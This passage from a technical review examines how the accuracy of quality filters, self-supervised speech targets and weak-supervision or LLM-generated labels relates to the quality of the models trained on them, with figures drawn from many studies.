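Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that quality filters help mainly by removing bad text on a large scale, not by finding a small subset of excellent text. Results from Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *ScalingFilter*, fit this view. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on text chosen by different methods, each keeping 70% of the documents. Random selection gave an average accuracy of 48.2% on seven tasks. A binary classifier gave 50.7%, importance sampling 50.5%, and a rule that dropped the most and least predictable pages 50.2%.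 Their own method, which keeps the pages where a large language model's predictions improve most on a small one's, gave 51.3%. These methods define quality in very different ways, yet they all beat random selection by at least two points and finished within about one point of each other. They probably agreed on most of the worst pages.

Li and colleagues also varied the text used to train their two scoring models. Data selected by models trained on Wikipedia led to a score of 51.1%, compared with 50.3% for models trained on an unfiltered crawl. This drop is far smaller than the one Fang and colleagues saw when an image filter's training data included raw pairs. The greater sensitivity to contaminated training data may be specific to image filters, or it may come from their much stricter selection.

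For four of Nait Saada and colleagues' five trusted collections, exam accuracy generally kept rising as they kept less of the crawl. The exception was a collection of mathematical web pages, with which very strict filtering lowered the score, perhaps because the selected text became too specialised. The continued rise with the other four is a difficulty for the noise-removal view, because a benefit that came only from removing junk should level off once the junk is gone. Strict filters apparently do more than remove junk, most likely by steering the data towards the kind of text that improves benchmark scores.

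### Whether quality is a single scale

A quality score places every page on a single scale from bad to good, and Nait Saada and colleagues devised a test of whether such a scale exists. They call a cleaner dataset A better conditioned than a dirtier dataset B if a model trained on A predicts B's text better than a model trained on B does. This can happen because real training is imperfect, and a model may learn grammar and facts faster from clean text, then apply them to messy text. With unlimited data and perfect training, the model trained on B would predict B's text best.

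To check that the test can detect quality, the team shuffled the words in varying shares of the documents, trained a model at each level of damage and tested every model on every level. Models trained on less damaged text generally did better on more damaged text than models trained on the more damaged text itself. The main exception was the model trained without any shuffled documents. Otherwise, the levels formed the single order expected of a real scale of quality.

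The classifier's scores produced no such order. When the team divided the crawl into bands by score, models trained on high-scoring bands did not generally do better on lower ones. Models trained on some middling bands even predicted the top 5% better than a model trained on it. The team suggests that the middling bands may contain more varied text. It concludes that the score reflects similarity of style or subject, and that filtering by it mainly brings the data closer to the benchmarks.

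That conclusion is a little too strong if it means the scores contain no information about quality, because the bottom 30% of pages also did worse than the middle bands. The score may separate bad pages from acceptable ones reasonably well without reliably ranking the acceptable ones. The test also measures prediction of web text, so a developer who mainly cares about exam questions could reasonably accept a filter that fails it.

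No trusted collection was best for every task. KnowledgePile was stronger on tests of factual knowledge, while a mixture of chatbot instructions and Reddit explanations did fairly well across tasks. Comparing the accuracy of two quality classifiers therefore makes limited sense if they were trained on different collections, because what counts as a correct answer differs between them.

### Selecting too strictly

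The developers of GPT-3 used a quality classifier to discard about 98.7% of their web data. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, tested the effect of stricter filtering with a similar classifier, which distinguished ordinary web pages from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The filter randomly let some low-scoring pages through, and Gao varied its strictness so that it discarded between 41% and 93% of documents. Stricter filters drew on more raw text, so every training set was 40 gigabytes. As filtering became stricter, average accuracy over 13 tasks rose and then fell, and on almost every task the strictest filter did not give the best model. This contradicted a common assumption at the time, that stricter filtering always gave better data as long as enough remained.

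Gao's explanation is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people optimise for it. Suppose that a page's score is the sum of its real quality Q and a superficial resemblance R to the trusted pages. If the two are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, the expected quality of a page with score S is

S × var(Q) / [var(Q) + var(R)]

where var is the variance, a measure of how widely a quantity varies. If both vary equally, only half of any increase in score is an increase in quality. This simple version predicts disappointing gains from strict filtering but not a fall, because expected quality still rises with the score. Something else must have become worse.

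A second experiment suggests that filtering reduced the variety of the data. Gao measured how much of each filtered set resembled books and how much resembled medical abstracts. The book-like share held steady until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then fell sharply. The share of medical text began to fall earlier. If the classifier had detected quality in general, both shares should have grown, since web junk doesn't resemble novels or abstracts. The models' scores on related tests also fell, but at somewhat stricter levels of filtering. The best threshold differed between tasks, which would be expected if each task depends on different subjects.

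Newer studies with much better classifiers support the same conclusion. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, trained models with one billion parameters on filtered web text in several languages. When they kept the top 15% of French pages instead of the top 10%, average accuracy rose from 40.6% to 42.1%. In Spanish it rose from 38.6% to 39.0%. Changing the random sample used to train the classifier could shift the French result by 0.8 points, so the French gain is probably real and the Spanish one may not be. In Arabic, keeping 56% worked better than keeping 10% or 20%, but the smaller selections held so little text that the team had to repeat them up to ten times, which could explain the difference. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) used looser cut-offs, at the 60th and 70th percentiles of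 the scores. Its classifiers beat hand-written rules, and in Spanish they did so while keeping over 9% more text.

Nait Saada and colleagues saw steady gains from strict filtering, which seems to conflict with these findings, but they relied mainly on one science exam, whereas Gao and Turki and colleagues averaged over varied tasks. A filter can keep improving a model on one kind of question after it has stopped helping with the rest. Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026), in *TBDFiltering*, found this pattern with the classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, a widely used public dataset. The classifier predicts how a large language model would rate a page's educational value from 0 to 5. Busa-Fekete and colleagues used it to filter three web datasets and trained models of three sizes on each. Compared with random selection, the filter improved results on the ARC science questions by a relative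 11%. On the other seven benchmarks, the average change was between −0.6% and +1.1%.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues also tested a filter that groups similar documents, asks a language model to rate a sample from each group, and keeps or discards whole groups where the ratings are clear enough. With the same question about educational value, this filter improved the average result on all eight benchmarks. Keeping whole groups might preserve more variety than picking top pages one at a time. But the two filters relied on ratings from different language models, so the researchers call their comparison inconclusive.

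### Comparing classifier scores with trained models

Few studies of text filters report both the classifier's test score and the results of models trained on the data it selected. The table lists the available comparisons, with the image filters for reference. Reflection's results, described earlier, are the only ones in which the classifier with the best test score also selected the data that produced the best model.

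| Source | Score of the classifier | Result of training | Do the rankings agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, image filters | ImageNet accuracy of various CLIP models | No correlation with the filter's accuracy | No |
| Reflection, web text | Its own classifier ranked first | Its own classifier ranked first | Yes at the top; lower ranks varied with the test |
| *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, Arabic | F1 of 0.91 for a writing-quality filter, 0.48 for an educational filter | 34.3% and 34.7%; 34.0% with neither | No, but the scores come from different tests |
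| *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, French | 82% accuracy for an educational filter; none given for its rival | Educational filter level with no filter; rival better | Unclear |
| Turki and colleagues, French | Rank correlation with a French-trained filter: 0.88 for a Nordic filter, 0.71 for a Romance one | French 40.9%, Nordic 41.5%, Romance 40.6% | Unclear; the gaps are within chance variation |

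In the Arabic case, the filter with about half the F1 gave the better model, but the two F1 scores measure different things. The 0.91 comes from 52 texts that people had sorted into good and bad. The 0.48 is an average of the F1 for separate levels of educational value, as rated by a language model. If a page's true rating is 4 and the classifier predicts 3, that counts as an error, but the filter still keeps the page because it keeps everything rated 2 or higher. The 0.48 therefore understates how well the classifier decides which pages to keep. The difference between the trained models, 0.4 points, is also about the size of the variation between repeated runs. The original FineWeb-Edu classifier has a similarly modest F1 of 0.50, and Turki and colleagues note that training on the text it selected matched training on 350 billion tokens of raw text, using a tenth as many tokens.

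In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025), a classifier separated pages with an educational rating of 3 or higher from the rest with 82% accuracy, but a model trained on the French pages it selected did no better than one trained on unfiltered text. Filtering with a classifier that used a different trusted collection, taken from the public dataset DCLM, gave better results. The 82% accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many pages had high ratings. Still, the choice of target evidently mattered, and neither classifier's accuracy could have shown which target was better.

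Turki and colleagues come closest to comparing classifiers that share a target. They trained filters on good and ordinary text in different languages and applied them all to French. A filter trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic ranked French pages much like the filter trained on French, and the data it selected produced a model at least as good. A filter trained on Romance languages other than French agreed less with the French filter, but its data was about as good too, so considerable disagreement over individual pages made little difference to the trained model. These comparisons measure agreement between filters rather than accuracy, and Turki and colleagues warn that their filters may have learned to recognise Wikipedia formatting or the layout of chatbot instructions.

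The same team replaced the random web pages used as negative examples with pages that an earlier classifier had scored between the 50th and 75th percentiles, which tend to be fluent but uninformative. These are harder to distinguish from good articles than random pages, which are often adverts or broken menus. In French, the change raised the accuracy of the model trained on the filtered data from 40.9% to 41.7% with a filter trained on French, and from 40.6% to 41.5% with one trained on many languages. In Spanish, accuracy rose from 38.6% to 38.9%. The gains are small but appear in all three comparisons. A test set of good articles and random web pages would probably not show this improvement, because both versions of the classifier can reject adverts and broken menus.

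## Training targets in self-supervised learning

In self-supervised learning, a developer computes training targets from the data itself, trains a model to predict them, and then trains the model further on the real task. The targets are used only for training, so an inaccurate labeller might still be useful. The clearest evidence comes from speech recognition, where researchers have measured both the accuracy of the targets and the quality of the models trained on them.

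### Predicting hidden codes

Recorded speech is plentiful but transcripts are expensive, so developers of speech recognisers often pretrain a model on audio alone and finetune it on a smaller amount of transcribed speech. A common pretraining method is masked prediction. A program called a quantizer assigns each short stretch of a recording one of a fixed set of numbered codes. The developer then hides parts of the recording, and the model learns to predict the codes of the hidden parts from the sound around them.

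Chiu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Random-Projection Quantizer for Speech Recognition*, built a quantizer that needs no training. Their method, BEST-RQ, describes each 40 milliseconds of sound by a list x of 320 numbers, which record how much energy the sound has at different frequencies. A matrix A turns this list into 16 numbers, and the quantizer finds the nearest of 8,192 vectors in a codebook. The code y is

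y = the i that minimises ‖ c_i / ‖c_i‖ − Ax / ‖Ax‖ ‖

where c_i is the i-th vector in the codebook and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. Chiu and colleagues fill the matrix and the codebook with random numbers before training and never change them. Only this set-up is random. Afterwards the same sound always gets the same code, and similar sounds often share one.

### Poor codes and good recognisers

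Chiu and colleagues measured the quantizer's own quality by training a small recogniser that received only the codes. They calculated its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. They ran the same test on two quantizers that had been trained to produce codes from which a second network could rebuild the sound. One had the same simple structure as the random quantizer, and the other was a Transformer, the type of network behind large language models.

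They also pretrained a 600-million-parameter recogniser on each quantizer's codes, using the Libri-Light audiobook collection, and finetuned it on 960 hours of transcribed speech. The table gives word error rates on clear recordings, with rates on harder recordings in brackets.

| Quantizer | Recogniser that receives only the codes | Recogniser pretrained to predict the codes |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 57.9% (72.8%) | 1.6% (2.9%) |
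| Trained, simple structure | 60.9% (75.2%) | 1.6% (2.9%) |
| Trained, Transformer | 17.6% (36.1%) | 1.6% (3.1%) |

The Transformer quantizer's codes worked far better than the random quantizer's as direct input, but no better as pretraining targets. A developer who chose a quantizer by how well its codes worked as input would have trained one ten times the size of the random quantizer without improving pretraining.

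But the final test left little room for a difference. Two other pretrained recognisers of the same size, built with more complicated methods, scored 1.5% and 1.7% on the clear recordings. Finetuning on 960 hours of transcripts may also have made up for weaknesses in the pretraining.

Chiu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1/64, 4/64, 16/64 and all of Libri-Light. The Transformer's codes produced the better recogniser when there was little audio, but the random quantizer caught up as the amount grew. Libri-Light holds about 60,000 hours of audio, so even the smallest share was over 900 hours, more than many languages have.

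### Why arbitrary codes can work

The codes don't have to match speech sounds one for one, as long as knowing the speech sound helps predict the code. Suppose all 8,192 codes are equally common, and each vowel or consonant can produce any of about 1,000 codes, depending on the speaker's voice and the background noise. With no information about a hidden stretch, the uncertainty about its code is 13 bits, since 2¹³ = 8,192. If the surrounding words imply that the hidden sound is a "t", about 1,000 codes remain and the uncertainty falls to about 10 bits. The model will rarely predict the exact code, but its predictions improve whenever it identifies the sound.

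This works only if the codes are consistent. If the quantizer drew a new random code for every stretch, context would not help and the model would learn nothing. In ordinary labels, consistent mistakes do more harm than random ones, but here consistency gives the model something to learn.

The codes must also preserve enough of the signal. Chiu and colleagues argue that the random quantizer preserves the distribution of the speech data. The model receives the sound as input, so finetuning can still teach it distinctions that the codes leave out.

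The quantizer should also use most of its codebook. If nine stretches in ten shared one code, the model could do well by always predicting that code. Chiu and colleagues found that pretraining went better when each training batch used a larger share of the codebook. They rescale the input to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 to keep the codes from collapsing into a small subset. Codebook use and model quality still varied with the random starting numbers, especially when data was limited.

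Finally, the task has to require context. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues tested this in *HuBERT* (2021) with a quantizer that groups similar stretches of sound into clusters and uses the cluster numbers as codes. They trained some models to predict the codes of hidden parts of the audio and others to predict the codes of visible parts. A model can predict the codes of visible parts just by imitating the quantizer.

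They also measured how well each set of codes matched phones, the individual sounds of speech. Their main measure, phone-normalised mutual information (PNMI), is the share of the uncertainty about the phone that knowing the code removes:

PNMI = 1 − H(phone | code) / H(phone)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. PNMI is 0 if the codes are unrelated to the phones and 1 if each code determines the phone. The table gives word error rates on difficult recordings after finetuning on 10 hours of transcribed speech.

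| Source of the targets | PNMI | Trained on hidden parts | Trained on visible parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 clusters of simple acoustic features | 0.24 | 17.9% | 96.4% |
| 500 clusters of simple acoustic features | 0.28 | 18.4% | 97.7% |
| 500 clusters of a first model's features | 0.64 | 11.9% | 23.3% |
| 500 clusters of a second model's features | 0.70 | 10.8% | 13.8% |
| A system trained on transcripts | 0.81 | 10.4% | 9.8% |

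With the same labels from 100 acoustic clusters, training a model to predict the hidden parts of the audio produced a usable recogniser, while training it to predict the visible parts produced one that got almost every word wrong. With the most accurate targets, predicting the visible parts worked slightly better. A labeller's accuracy therefore matters much more when the student can do its task by copying the labeller.

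### Better targets still help

Among the models that predicted hidden parts, word error fell from 17.9% to 10.8% as PNMI rose from 0.24 to 0.70. A further rise to 0.81 lowered the error by only 0.4 points. Higher PNMI went with lower word error across the five sources, except that 500 acoustic clusters had a higher PNMI than 100 but gave a slightly worse model.

Hsu and colleagues got better targets by repeated relabelling. They pretrained a model on acoustic clusters, clustered the features from one of its middle layers, and used the new clusters as targets for a fresh model. *DinoSR* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of cluster, using 256 clusters. If each cluster stands for its most common phone, acoustic clusters give the right phone 30% of the time and clusters from the first HuBERT model 60%, so the model had learned a more accurate grouping of sounds than the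 one it was trained to predict.

Longer training can partly make up for poor targets. With eight times as many training steps, the model trained on 100 acoustic clusters improved from 17.9% to 11.7%, about matching the model trained for the shorter time on the first model's clusters. But better targets probably keep some advantage. After 400,000 steps, acoustic clusters gave 12.3%, while the finished HuBERT model of the same size reached 9.0%, though Hsu and colleagues tuned that model more carefully.

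With less audio, pretraining may help only after the audio is relabelled. *Improved Speech Pre-Training with Supervision-Enhanced Acoustic Unit* (2022) reports a test on Turkmen with 500 hours of pretraining audio. After finetuning on 500 hours of transcripts, a model pretrained on first-round codes had a word error rate of 16.3%, compared with 16.2% without pretraining. Second-round codes lowered it to 12.9%. With only 100 hours of transcripts, first-round codes reduced the error rate from 53.6% to 35.9%, and second-round codes reduced it to 20.4%.

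In *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, Huo and Dunbar (2025) tested whether relabelling was the cause. They trained models on two prediction tasks, for one or two rounds each. With either task, second-round models represented words and phones better in their final layers, but those layers also lost information about who was speaking. Doubling the training time of a related model without relabelling did not improve how it represented words and phones. Targets that are better for transcription may therefore be worse for telling speakers apart.

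BEST-RQ's random codes can also be improved. In *Enhancing BEST-RQ Pseudo-Label Quality through Online Refinement for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced the random matrix with one that keeps the directions in which speech varies most. They also moved each codebook vector to the average of the stretches of speech assigned to it, and added a second codebook based on patterns in the model's middle layers. They pretrained on 960 hours of audio. The table gives word error rates on difficult recordings.

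| Transcripts for finetuning | No pretraining | Random codes | Refined codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 14.7% | 10.1% | 8.8% |
| 10 hours | 39.2% | 12.6% | 11.2% |
| 1 hour | 93.0% | 16.9% | 14.8% |

Random codes alone account for 78% of the total improvement with 100 hours of transcripts and 97% with one hour. Refining the codes removes another 11% to 13% of the errors in each row. Here, random codes are good enough to make pretraining worthwhile, but a developer would still need to refine them to get the best recogniser. The comparison slightly favours random codes, because Xu and colleagues tried five random starting points and kept the best.

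Some developers now give a random quantizer better inputs. *Spark-Audio 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes applying BEST-RQ's quantizer to features from a recogniser trained on transcripts in many languages. *BiRQ* (2025) instead applies it to the outputs of the model's own middle layers, and adds codes from the raw input to keep training stable.

### Cases where accuracy is a poor guide

Measures of target accuracy depend partly on the number of codes. If every stretch of sound had its own code, each code would match exactly one phone, but the codes would be useless as targets. *Biased Self-supervised learning for ASR* (2022) describes purity, a measure of how closely codes and true labels correspond, as highly correlated with final word error. It also notes that a model's accuracy at predicting the codes can rise just because there are fewer codes.

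PNMI is even less reliable for comparing different methods. DinoSR takes its codes from a slowly updated copy of the model being trained. In the layer that Liu, Chang and colleagues examined, these codes had a PNMI of 0.57, slightly below the 0.60 for clusters from the first HuBERT model. Yet after finetuning on 10 hours of transcribed speech, DinoSR had a word error rate of 7.6% on difficult recordings, compared with 9.4% for HuBERT. DinoSR predicts codes from eight layers at once, and that or another design difference probably outweighed the small difference in PNMI.

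In one study, the codes that seemed worse were better training targets. *Towards End-to-end Unsupervised Speech Recognition* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) describes a recogniser trained without transcripts. The recogniser converts features from a pretrained speech model into phones, while a second network is trained to distinguish its output from real phone sequences. Because the recogniser could pass this test with plausible sequences unrelated to the audio, the team also trained it to predict a code for each stretch of audio.

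Without codes, the average phone error rate was 15.9%. With 64 clusters of simple acoustic features it was 13.6%, and with 64 clusters of the pretrained model's features it was 15.5%. HuBERT's measurements would suggest the opposite order, because clusters of learned features usually match phones much better. One possible explanation is that the recogniser already received the learned features as input, so predicting their clusters added little, while acoustic clusters added information from the sound itself. The advantage disappeared with 128 acoustic clusters, which gave an error rate of 16.8%, worse than with no codes. Results also varied by about one or two points between runs, so some of the improvement with 64 acoustic clusters may be luck.

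Two sets of targets with the same top labels can also train different models. S-JEPA, a speech model from 2026, learns from soft targets, which spread probability over 100 clusters. The target for a stretch of speech might be 70% cluster 12, 20% cluster 40 and 10% cluster 7. In *Cluster Assignments in Soft Targets Shape Speech Representations*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the most likely cluster and all the probability values, but randomly reassigned the smaller values to other clusters. An accuracy measure based only on the most likely cluster would score the two sets equally.

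The team trained simple classifiers to identify phones from each model's features. The original targets gave accuracy 1.55, 0.12 and 1.07 percentage points higher in three training runs. In the first run, the team continued training both models without the reassignment, and the gap remained, at 1.77 points, after 100,000 more steps. The smaller probabilities evidently carry useful information about which sounds are alike. But the size of the effect is uncertain, because the initial training used only 20 hours of speech and the effect almost disappeared in one run.

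### Images and text

A similar experiment with images suggests that differences in target quality shrink when models are trained on other models' features. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Target Representations for Masked Autoencoders*, trained image models to predict a teacher network's features for hidden parts of a picture. They compared five teachers, four of them trained networks and one with random weights. When finetuned on ImageNet, the teachers reached between 77.3% and 83.6% accuracy, with the random network last. Their students reached between 83.4% and 84.3%, in the same order. When those students became teachers for a second round, the new students all reached between 84.3% and 84.5%, and the one descended from the random network tied for first. Teacher accuracy therefore predicted the students' ranking after one round, although the students differed much less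 than their teachers, and it predicted almost nothing after two rounds.

In text, using a stronger model to create the training examples can even make training worse. *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) uses a small language model, the generator, to replace some words in a passage with plausible alternatives, and trains the main model to decide whether each word is original or replaced. The labels are always correct because the program can compare the passage with the original, so the generator's quality affects only how hard the replacements are to detect.

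The best generators were between a quarter and half the size of the main model. All the models trained for the same number of steps, which gave larger generators the advantage of more computation, so the success of the smaller ones is fairly convincing. Clark and colleagues suspect that a strong generator makes the task too hard, forcing the main model to use much of its capacity to model the generator instead of the language. A replication, *Efficient transfer learning for NLP with ELECTRA* (2021), found that training a small version collapsed when the generator was at least half the main model's size.

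A less accurate generator isn't always better, though. Clark and colleagues trained one to fool the main model, and it filled in hidden words with 58% accuracy, compared with 65% for the ordinary generator. The main model performed worse than with the ordinary generator, which they attribute partly to the lower accuracy and partly to a lack of variety in the replacements.

### Discarding the target after pretraining

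Before finetuning, developers discard the quantizer and the layer that predicts its codes. The recogniser then learns to output words from real transcripts, so it doesn't copy the quantizer's errors the way a student trained on a labeller's final answers can copy the labeller's errors.

Poor targets do affect the pretrained model somewhat. Hsu and colleagues found that the last few layers of the first HuBERT model matched phones much less well than its middle layers, and suggested that those layers had learned to reproduce the poor targets. Huo and Dunbar found the same decline in first-round models, but a much smaller one in second-round models. Finetuning can repair these layers because it continues to train them on correct transcripts.

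The success of random codes is therefore relevant where labels are used only to prepare a model for later training on correct labels. It does not justify using an inaccurate classifier to label complaints or harmful text if the student model is trained to reproduce those labels.

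## Labels from noisy rules and from teacher models

A student model trained to predict a labeller's answers, without later training on correct labels, is often more accurate than the labels it learned from. Sometimes the less accurate labeller produces the better student. The student's accuracy depends largely on whether it can reproduce the labeller's errors from the information it receives.

### Combining rough rules

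Programmatic weak supervision replaces labelling by hand with a set of short programs, called rules. *WRENCH* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for such methods, describes the usual procedure. Each rule looks at an item and either votes for a class or abstains. A label model combines the votes into one label for each item, or into a probability for each class. The developer then trains an ordinary classifier, the end model, on the items and their combined labels. People usually write the rules, though *ScriptoriumWS* (2025) uses a language model to write them.

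The simplest label model is a majority vote. Others give more weight to rules that seem more accurate. Suppose a shop sorts reviews into complaints and praise with three rules that each vote on every review. One uses the star rating and is right 90% of the time. The others check whether the text mentions a refund and whether the customer contacted support, and each is right 70% of the time. A five-star review mentions a refund, and its writer had contacted support, so two rules vote for "complaint" and one for "praise". If the rules err independently and the classes are equally common, the odds that the review is a complaint are

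(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 0.6

This is a probability of 38%, so the weighted vote labels the review praise with a probability of 62%. The majority vote would label it a complaint.

The shop doesn't need true labels to estimate the three accuracies, because it can work them out from how often the rules agree. Let c be twice a rule's accuracy minus 1. If two rules err independently, and equally often on both classes, the share of reviews on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree equals c₁c₂. With three rules,

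c₁² = (c₁c₂)(c₁c₃) / (c₂c₃)

Here the star rule agrees with each of the other two rules on 66% of reviews, and those two agree with each other on 58%. The differences between the agreement and disagreement rates are 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16, so c₁² is 0.64, c₁ is 0.8, and the star rule's accuracy is 90%.

The weak point is the assumption that rules make their mistakes independently. Customers who want a refund often contact support, so those two rules may make the same mistakes, and the calculation treats their agreement as a sign of accuracy. *End-to-End Weak Supervision* (Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski, 2021) tested an extreme case. It started with one rule that was always right and one that voted at random, then duplicated the random rule up to 2,000 times. Label models that assume independence led to an AUC of about 0.5, no better than guessing. The paper's own method, WeaSEL, trains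 the label model and the end model together, each on the other's predictions, and matched a model trained on the true labels.

### How a model can beat its labels

Suppose the shop uses only the star rule and trains an end model that reads only the text. All 100 reviews containing "stopped working" are complaints, but ten customers clicked five stars by mistake, so the rule labels only 90 correctly. The end model can't distinguish those ten reviews from the rest by their stars. It learns that the phrase usually means a complaint and classifies all 100 correctly.

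If the end model also received the star rating, it could learn to copy the rule, including its ten mistakes. A model that reads the text can copy the errors of the "refund" rule in the same way.

*Ground Truth Inference for Weakly Supervised Entity Matching* (Wu, Chu and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example from entity matching, the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing. The researchers wrote 13 rules to match product listings from Amazon and Google. The rules' combined labels had an F1 of 0.555, but an end model trained on those labels reached 0.741. The researchers attribute the improvement to information in the text that the rules ignored. The same end model reached at most 0.845 with true labels, so training on labels whose F1 was 0.445 short of perfect lowered its F1 by only about 0.10.

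On listings from two other shops, Abt and Buy.com, the result went the other way. The labels had an F1 of 0.906 and the end model only 0.673. True labels would hardly have helped, since they raised the end model to just 0.692. The end model was the bottleneck, and the shop would have done better to use the combined rules directly. Across all 11 datasets, the labels averaged 0.861, the end models 0.866 and end models trained on true labels 0.897, so large gains like the one on Amazon and Google were unusual. (The scores for labels cover all candidate pairs and those for end models only a held-out fifth.)

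An end model can also classify items on which every rule abstains, an advantage that a score for the labels doesn't measure. In one of Rühling Cachay and colleagues' tasks, finding mentions of married couples in news articles, only 26% of the training examples received any vote, compared with 66% for their Amazon reviews. Zhang and colleagues found that many of the best end models used a training method called COSINE, which also learns from the items without votes.

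### Comparing the labels with the end models

WRENCH covers 22 datasets and more than 120 combinations of methods. In its cleanest comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained the language model BERT to tag names and other terms in text, using labels from eight label models. Averaged over eight datasets, F1 ranged from 38.6 to 66.3 for the labels and from 49.1 to 66.5 for the trained models. The label models ranked in the same order on both measures, except for one adjacent pair that swapped places. Label quality therefore seems to be a good guide to the trained model's performance when the end model stays fixed and the differences in label quality are large.

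End models didn't always score higher than the labels they were trained on. On a set of restaurant queries, majority-vote labels had an F1 of 48.7. BERT scored 43.0 when trained on those labels and 78.9 when trained on true labels. The rules there covered few of the terms, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the network overfitted to incomplete labels. In a task on chemicals and diseases, a label model applied directly to the test data scored 69.6, while the best end model trained on true labels scored 65.9. Rules can draw on databases as well as the text, which may explain why they beat a model that uses only the text.

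Small differences in label quality are less informative. In *Learning Hyper Label Model for Programmatic Weak Supervision*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) built a label model by training a neural network on artificial tables of votes. They compared it with majority vote and with MeTaL, the default label model in a popular software package. Each cell in the results table gives the labels' score, then the score of the end model trained on them. The scores are accuracy for Yelp and SemEval and F1 for SMS and Census, so the average mixes the two.

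| Dataset | Majority vote | MeTaL | Hyper label model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (reviews) | 74.4 → 74.2 | 74.4 → 70.5 | 74.4 → 75.7 |
| SemEval (relations between words) | 84.2 → 76.8 | 84.2 → 83.1 | 84.2 → 82.8 |
| SMS (spam) | 84.0 → 83.5 | 57.7 → 87.3 | 84.1 → 82.4 |
| Census (income) | 22.2 → 31.7 | 51.1 → 11.6 | 56.1 → 56.3 |
| Average of 14 datasets | 65.0 → 66.7 | 65.5 → 65.2 | 69.0 → 69.4 |

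On Yelp and SemEval, the three label models tied on accuracy, but their end models differed by five or six points. Wu, Chen and colleagues say the hyper label model produces better end models than majority vote in such ties because its probabilities are more informative. Accuracy doesn't measure this, but an end model trained on probabilities learns much less from a label of 0.51 than from one of 0.99. Zhang and colleagues also found that training on probabilities, or soft labels, usually worked better than training on only the most likely class, especially with deeper networks.

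On SMS and Census, MeTaL's end-model scores moved in the opposite direction from its label scores. Some of this could be noise, because the label scores cover each whole dataset and the end-model scores cover only the test part. The method with the best end-model results overall also had the best labels on average, but the half-point difference in label score between MeTaL and majority vote did not predict which would produce the better end model.

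Rühling Cachay and colleagues tried six settings of Snorkel, a label model, and kept the one whose labels had the highest AUC on a small set with true labels. On Amazon reviews, the end model trained on those labels had an F1 of 80.5, compared with 84.2 for one trained on a majority vote. Snorkel did better than the majority vote on three of the other four tasks and slightly worse on the fourth. They point out that a separate label model is fitted without using the end model's predictions. WeaSEL, which does use them, reached an F1 of 86.6 on the Amazon reviews.

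A team without true labels can't measure either score. Maia Polo, Maity and colleagues (2023), in *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification*, show how to calculate a range for the end model's accuracy instead. Suppose that, for reviews with a certain pattern of votes, the label model estimates that 80% are complaints, and the end model classifies 90% as complaints. The overlap between the two groups is unknown, so the end model's accuracy could be anywhere from 70%, if every review it calls praise is really a complaint, to 90%, if all of those reviews are praise. The range is only as reliable as the label model's estimate of 80%. Maia Polo and colleagues also cite evidence that weak supervision often works well only when developers have some correct labels for validation, and that training directly on those labels can do about as well.

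### Language models as labellers

Developers now often train a small classifier on labels from a large language model. This works well for easy tasks. In *Poodle* (2025), a language model labelled film reviews as positive or negative with 92.6% accuracy, and BERT trained on such labels was competitive with the language model.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured how worsening labels affect a student model that reads a message and picks one of several options, such as the department that should handle it. A language model wrote the 2,818 training messages and their answers, and Khan and Misri then replaced some answers with wrong ones. Confusable errors always replace an option with the one that well-trained students most often mistake for it.

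| Errors added to the training labels | Labels still right | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 86.9% |
| 10% random | 90% | 86.7% |
| 20% random | 80% | 83.5% |
| 40% random | 60% | 78.2% |
| 20% confusable | 80% | 79.5% |

With 40% random errors, the student was far more accurate than its labels. With 20% confusable errors, it was no more accurate than its labels and lost more than twice as much accuracy as with 20% random errors. Random errors are spread over several wrong answers, so each is rare compared with the right one, whereas confusable errors all go to the same wrong answer. The right answer is still four times as common as that wrong answer, so more data should reduce the loss, as it does for random errors. Each noisy result comes from one training run, and Khan and Misri used the test items to choose the confusable pairs, which may exaggerate the difference slightly.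 The original answers also contain errors, and another language model disagreed with 3.5% of those in the test set.

*Training Lightweight Gaze Models without Target Gaze Annotation* (Lewis and Fu, 2026) compared eleven sources of labels for predicting where a person in a video is looking. The targets are points in the image, so this is not strictly classification, but the experiment is an unusually direct test because the student models, the 361,045 training examples and the training method stayed the same. Gaze-LLE and MTGS are specialist gaze models, and InternVL3 is a general model for text and images. Errors are average distances from the human annotation, on a scale where the image is 1 wide and 1 high.

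| Source of the labels | Error of the labels | Error of the small student | Error of the larger student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotation | 0 | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| MTGS | 0.099 | 0.204 | 0.185 |
| Gaze-LLE | 0.114 | 0.204 | 0.187 |
| InternVL3 with an object detector | 0.208 | 0.247 | 0.238 |
| Centre of the image | 0.294 | 0.294 | 0.294 |
| InternVL3 | 0.334 | 0.333 | 0.330 |

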